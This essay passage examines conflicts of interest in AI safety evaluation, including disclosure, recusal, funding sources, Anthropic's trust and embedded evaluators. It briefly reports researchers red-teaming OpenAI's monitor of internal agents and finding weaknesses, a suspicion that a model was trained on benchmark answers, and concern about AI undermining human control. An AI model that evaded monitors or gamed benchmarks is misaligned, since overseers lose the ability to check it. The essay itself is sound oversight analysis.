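*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested both conditions with jars of coins. One person saw a jar briefly from a distance and guessed its value, earning more for an accurate guess. An adviser examined the jar up close and suggested a figure. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, while others earned more when it was high. Only some of the guessers whose advisers gained from high guesses knew this.

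Advisers with no conflict of interest suggested about $16 on average. Those with a hidden conflict suggested about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested about $24, so disclosure roughly doubled the exaggeration, from $4 to $8. People who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by only about $4 more than people whose advisers had no conflict, which was half of what they needed to offset the exaggeration.

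The researchers had two explanations. An adviser who expects people to discount his advice may exaggerate to compensate, and one who has disclosed his interest may feel he has done his duty and can push harder. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both mechanisms in further experiments, and also found that people discounted biased advice better when they saw unbiased advice next to it. If the same is true of AI, readers can judge a company's risk report better alongside an outside review than alongside a statement of the company's interests.

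Other laboratory experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. That would be little comfort in AI safety, where most of the suspected bias is honest. (Cain was defending his own earlier finding, so he has an interest here too.)

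Real advisers also have reputations to protect, which might restrain them. Deck and Tracy tested this in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, again with coin jars. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can still make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

Disclosure works better when people can still avoid the conflict of interest. In experiments that Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein published in 2014, advisers could turn down an arrangement that gave them a reason to mislead, and more of them turned it down when they knew they would have to disclose it. An AI safety group would therefore gain most by disclosing its conflicts before it accepts the money. Open Philanthropy disclosed its advisers' ties to OpenAI at the end of the page announcing the 2017 grant, when readers could respond only with suspicion.

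### Stepping aside

Recusal removes the person with the conflict from the decision, so nobody has to guess how far to discount their opinion. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) requires Apollo to remove from each evaluation "any individual who is considered to have a financial interest" in the organisation being tested.

A grantmaker that copied this rule would catch fewer conflicts than it might expect. If Open Philanthropy had applied it to the OpenAI grant, the two technical advisers who worked at OpenAI would have had to step aside. Karnofsky might not have had to, because his ties to the advisers were personal rather than financial.

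Accountants have a stricter standard. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest. The article quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges appreciates the candour but thinks that many METR staff would not meet the accountants' standard.

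Strict recusal would be hard to apply in so small a field. Suppose ten people in the world can judge a technical proposal, and six of them have lived with, dated or worked beside somebody on the applicant's team. Recusal leaves four. If two of those are busy and one has a grudge, the decision falls to a single person, or to somebody who doesn't understand the proposal. A funder could reasonably let a conflicted expert answer questions and then leave before the vote, although the expert's friends would still be voting.

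Recusal can't remove an interest that everyone in the organisation shares. METR could recuse every employee who has a friend at Anthropic, and the remaining staff would still have less work if Anthropic stopped cooperating. METR promises to reduce its conflicts where possible and disclose the rest in its reports. Readers must then judge how much to discount its findings, as the people guessing at coin jars had to do with the advice they were given.

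### Refusing the money

METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. This rules out the most obvious source of bias, which is payment by the companies it assesses. METR also bans donations from staff of frontier AI companies, including gifts made "at the direction of" those staff, so an engineer at OpenAI can't get round the rule by donating through a charitable fund.

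Refusing this money makes it harder for METR to hire. It needs people who understand how the companies train their models, and Barnes explains that it has to compete with those same companies for them. So far METR has found the money elsewhere. In August 2026 it announced in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

METR does accept free model use, and it depends on the companies for access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is unusually frank about how this dependence affected a pilot assessment of several companies. METR let the companies withdraw silently, set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and tried not to invite comparisons between them. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

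Careful writers often leave out weak claims. But if METR was stricter about weak claims that criticised a company than about those that flattered one, its report would favour the companies even if every sentence in it were true. Comparing the drafts with the published version could show whether this happened.

Apollo, by contrast, generally asks its clients for the market rate, because it thinks evaluators should earn a fair price, as inspectors in older industries do. It refuses any fee that depends on the result, and it won't take separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates. These rules remove the temptation to sell a good verdict outright. But a client that dislikes an honest verdict can hire another evaluator next year, and Apollo would lose the fee. METR could lose its access in the same way but could still pay its staff.

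Epoch AI took money from OpenAI in 2024 and, for a while, gave up the right to disclose it. That November Epoch published FrontierMath, a test of hundreds of very hard problems that mathematicians had written for it. Most of the problems were secret so that nobody could train a model on the answers. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25 percent of them. Earlier models had solved less than 2 percent. Epoch added a note to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support only after that announcement.

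In January 2025 somebody complained on LessWrong that many of the mathematicians had never heard about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director and later a co-founder of Mechanize, replied that the contract had prevented Epoch from revealing that role until around o3's launch. He also confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had agreed not to train on them, but only verbally. He admitted that Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors.

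Epoch promised to tell future contributors about any agreements on industry funding and data access before they started work, and to disclose those agreements publicly. It also withheld a set of problems from OpenAI so that it could check OpenAI's scores itself.

None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. The released version of o3 scored only about 10 percent when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but it wasn't the version OpenAI had tested in December, it had less computing power, and Epoch had changed the set of problems. But the test was less useful as a result of what happened. People wanted an independent benchmark so they wouldn't have to take a company's word for how good its model was, and for a month they unknowingly relied on OpenAI's word.

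The secrecy also took a choice away from the mathematicians, some of whom might have refused to help OpenAI or asked for more money. A promise to disclose is most useful to people who haven't yet done the work, because they can still make that choice.

### Depending on several donors

An organisation that refuses money from AI companies still needs other funders. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists five grants from Coefficient Giving between March 2025 and October 2026, totalling about $34.6 million. One was $70,000 for FrontierMath, two months after the row about OpenAI. Coefficient Giving has no model to sell, so it has no reason to want a flattering score for o3. But it has justified its own hurry partly by the pace of AI progress, which Epoch measures.

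METR has a longer list of backers, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the UK government's AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street.

Having more donors can reduce the risk that an unwelcome finding will force a nonprofit to close. Suppose each donor has a 20 percent chance of leaving because of the finding. A nonprofit with one donor has a 20 percent chance of losing all its income. With ten equal donors who decide separately, it would still lose a fifth of its income on average, but the chance of losing half or more is only about 3 percent. A director can plan for a bad year much more easily than for closure, so she has less reason to soften the finding.

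The protection depends on the donors deciding separately. If all ten ask the same well-connected friend whether the nonprofit is still sound, the chance of losing everything goes back up to 20 percent. A long list of funders can therefore make a nonprofit look better protected than it is.

Several donors can also have the same interest. Schmidt Sciences gives away part of the fortune of Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, which builds some of the models METR studies. This tie is much weaker than a payment from Google, and METR has many other backers. Government money has a more obvious advantage because a government doesn't get richer when a lab's shares rise. Ministers who want AI investment may still prefer reassuring findings, though.

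A new funder helps most if it chooses grantees by different standards. If a foundation new to AI safety asks the existing grantmakers whom to support, it may only amplify their choices, as the public funder did in Holman and Bruner's simulations.

### Giving control to people with no shares

The safeguards described so far mostly limit who influences a judgement. A company can also change who has power over its managers. Anthropic tried this with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it described publicly in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. The Trust holds a special class of share that lets it elect some of the company's directors. Under the original plan, that number would rise in stages to a majority of the board.

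Anthropic chose the first trustees, and trustees elect their successors after consulting the company. The Trust picked software executive Jay Kreps as a director in May 2024 and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings a year later.

The power of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust to elect directors addresses a problem that disclosure and recusal do not. If Anthropic's managers wanted to release a dangerous model because investors expected it, directors elected by the Trust could block the release or replace the managers. If ordinary shareholders elected those directors instead, the shareholders would probably replace them before they could do either.

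The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman argued in 2024 that the Trust might nevertheless be powerless. Anthropic had said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, but hadn't said how large. If a few big investors could assemble the votes, the Trust would control the board only as long as they allowed it. Anthropic called this a failsafe, because the arrangement was an experiment and might need correcting. That is a fair reason for the clause, but investors would have most reason to use it in the kind of dispute the Trust exists to settle.

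The trustees' main power is also rather indirect, because they choose directors, who oversee the managers who decide what to do with a model. A trustee with no shares may pick a director with excellent business judgement and no particular views about AI catastrophe, and that director will get most of her information from managers who own shares.

A board can have the legal power to make a decision and still be forced to reverse it, as happened at OpenAI. In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company dismissed Sam Altman, saying he hadn't been consistently candid with them. Most of the directors had no shares in the company. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft. Many of them expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed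 him left the board.

Money wasn't the only reason. The board had explained itself badly, and many employees plainly liked Altman. But a board without a financial stake still has to run a company whose staff, investors and suppliers have one, and the directors couldn't set aside those people's financial interests as easily as their own.

### Letting outsiders look inside

An outside audit could be stronger, because it can produce evidence the company would rather not publish. In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to give embedded evaluators continuing access to Anthropic, roughly like an employee's. They would report incidents and check whether the company kept its safety commitments. Altman promised something similar at OpenAI.

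Anthropic picked Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, was to test Anthropic's models and safeguards, and each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or settled how to fund them. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic would pay for Accenture's work directly for now, but thought the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

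On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter asking for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They wanted evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the AI companies they judged, and to accept no payment that depended on their findings. Accenture looks like a poor fit for the first condition. It had formed a joint business group with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring Claude to large companies, and it sells businesses and governments help with adopting AI. If it reported that Claude was unsafe, it would lose some of this other business as well as an evaluation contract.

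METR is a better example, since it was willing to use its own funds. David Sacks and other critics have questioned its independence too, because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

#### Who controls the report

An auditor who can't publish her findings may still help the company but is of little use to anyone outside it. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". But as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but wasn't asking to approve the full text.

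The companies' worry about secrets is reasonable. An evaluator may move from one laboratory to its rival, and METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But the same fact can be both a trade secret and a safety problem. If a company trains its models in a way that makes them harder to control, it could redact the paragraph about it to protect the method or to hide the problem, and an outsider can't tell which.

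By mid-October Anthropic had agreed to more. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access:

1. Evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's work on chemical and biological weapons, starts here.
2. Evaluators see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, and they can publicly dispute them.
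3. Evaluators have similar rights to publish, together with access like an employee's. So far only METR has reached this level.

Even the six METR staff embedded at Anthropic can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. They also work separately from the rest of METR. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the embedded team is doing. This separation mainly protects Anthropic's secrets, but it might also make it slightly easier for the team to displease Anthropic without making things awkward for colleagues who work with the company.

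Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it. It compares them with the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank can't dismiss its examiners, while Anthropic chose its evaluators and can stop cooperating with them. Gyges therefore argues that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it.

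#### What the audits have found

The early results are better than that objection might suggest. On 5 November METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which assessed what Anthropic had said in August about AI speeding up its own research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

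One disagreement was over how to report a speed-up. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public report described it as large but less than a doubling. The private version gave a central estimate just below a factor of two, described this as more likely too high than too low, and added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

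Anthropic's public wording was true, but like the medical device consultant's small choices, it was the option that made the company look furthest from a threshold. METR caught this by comparing it with the private version, which no outside reader could have done.

Brinsa complains that the public received METR's verdict without the evidence. For this review, Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't already public. METR could disclose the redactions and whether any finding depended on the redacted material, which is much better than silent editing. Readers still have to trust METR's description of what was removed, so METR's independence matters as much as Anthropic's.

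A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents, and METR reported in October that they had found several new weaknesses. Three weeks is much less than continuing access. But a monitoring system either catches an attack or misses it, so the result depends less on judgement than an overall verdict on risk does.

#### From promises to law

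Six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so a company that drops its auditor risks little more than embarrassment.

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, a law that requires annual independent audits from 2028, so a company can't simply stop being audited after a bad year. But a law can make audits compulsory and still let the company choose and pay the auditor, which can bias the audit, as has happened in other industries.

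American law already required public companies to have their accounts audited when Enron collapsed in 2001. The year before, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from the audit and about $27 million from other work for Enron. Congress responded by banning auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, requiring a committee of each company's independent directors to hire the auditor, and creating a public body to inspect auditors. In their letter about embedded evaluators, the researchers ask for the first of these protections, but nobody yet inspects the evaluators.

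Credit-rating agencies had a similar problem. The companies that sold mortgage securities paid the agencies to rate them. Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. Bad forecasting explains some of those downgrades, since many people with no fees at stake also misjudged the housing market. But the agencies had little reason to examine the securities more closely, because the sellers could take their business elsewhere.

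Suppose an evaluator earns $5 million a year from a company and expects to keep the contract for ten years. If an honest but harsh report creates a 30 percent chance of losing the contract, it costs the evaluator $15 million on average. If a regulator instead assigns evaluators at random for a fixed term and pays them from a common fund, the evaluator loses no income by reporting honestly.

The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an arrangement like this in the Indian state of Gujarat and published the results in 2013. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just under the legal limit. The researchers assigned auditors to a random half of the factories, paid these auditors a fixed fee from a central pool and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were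 about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories assigned to them then cut their pollution.

This is the best evidence that separating money from judgement works. Illinois or the AI companies could copy most of the design, but they would struggle to copy the checking. In Gujarat, a second inspector could take another reading from the same chimney. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standard safety claims that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute. Cotra, who now works at METR, wants the evidence itself made public so that people outside the companies and their chosen evaluators can argue about what it means.
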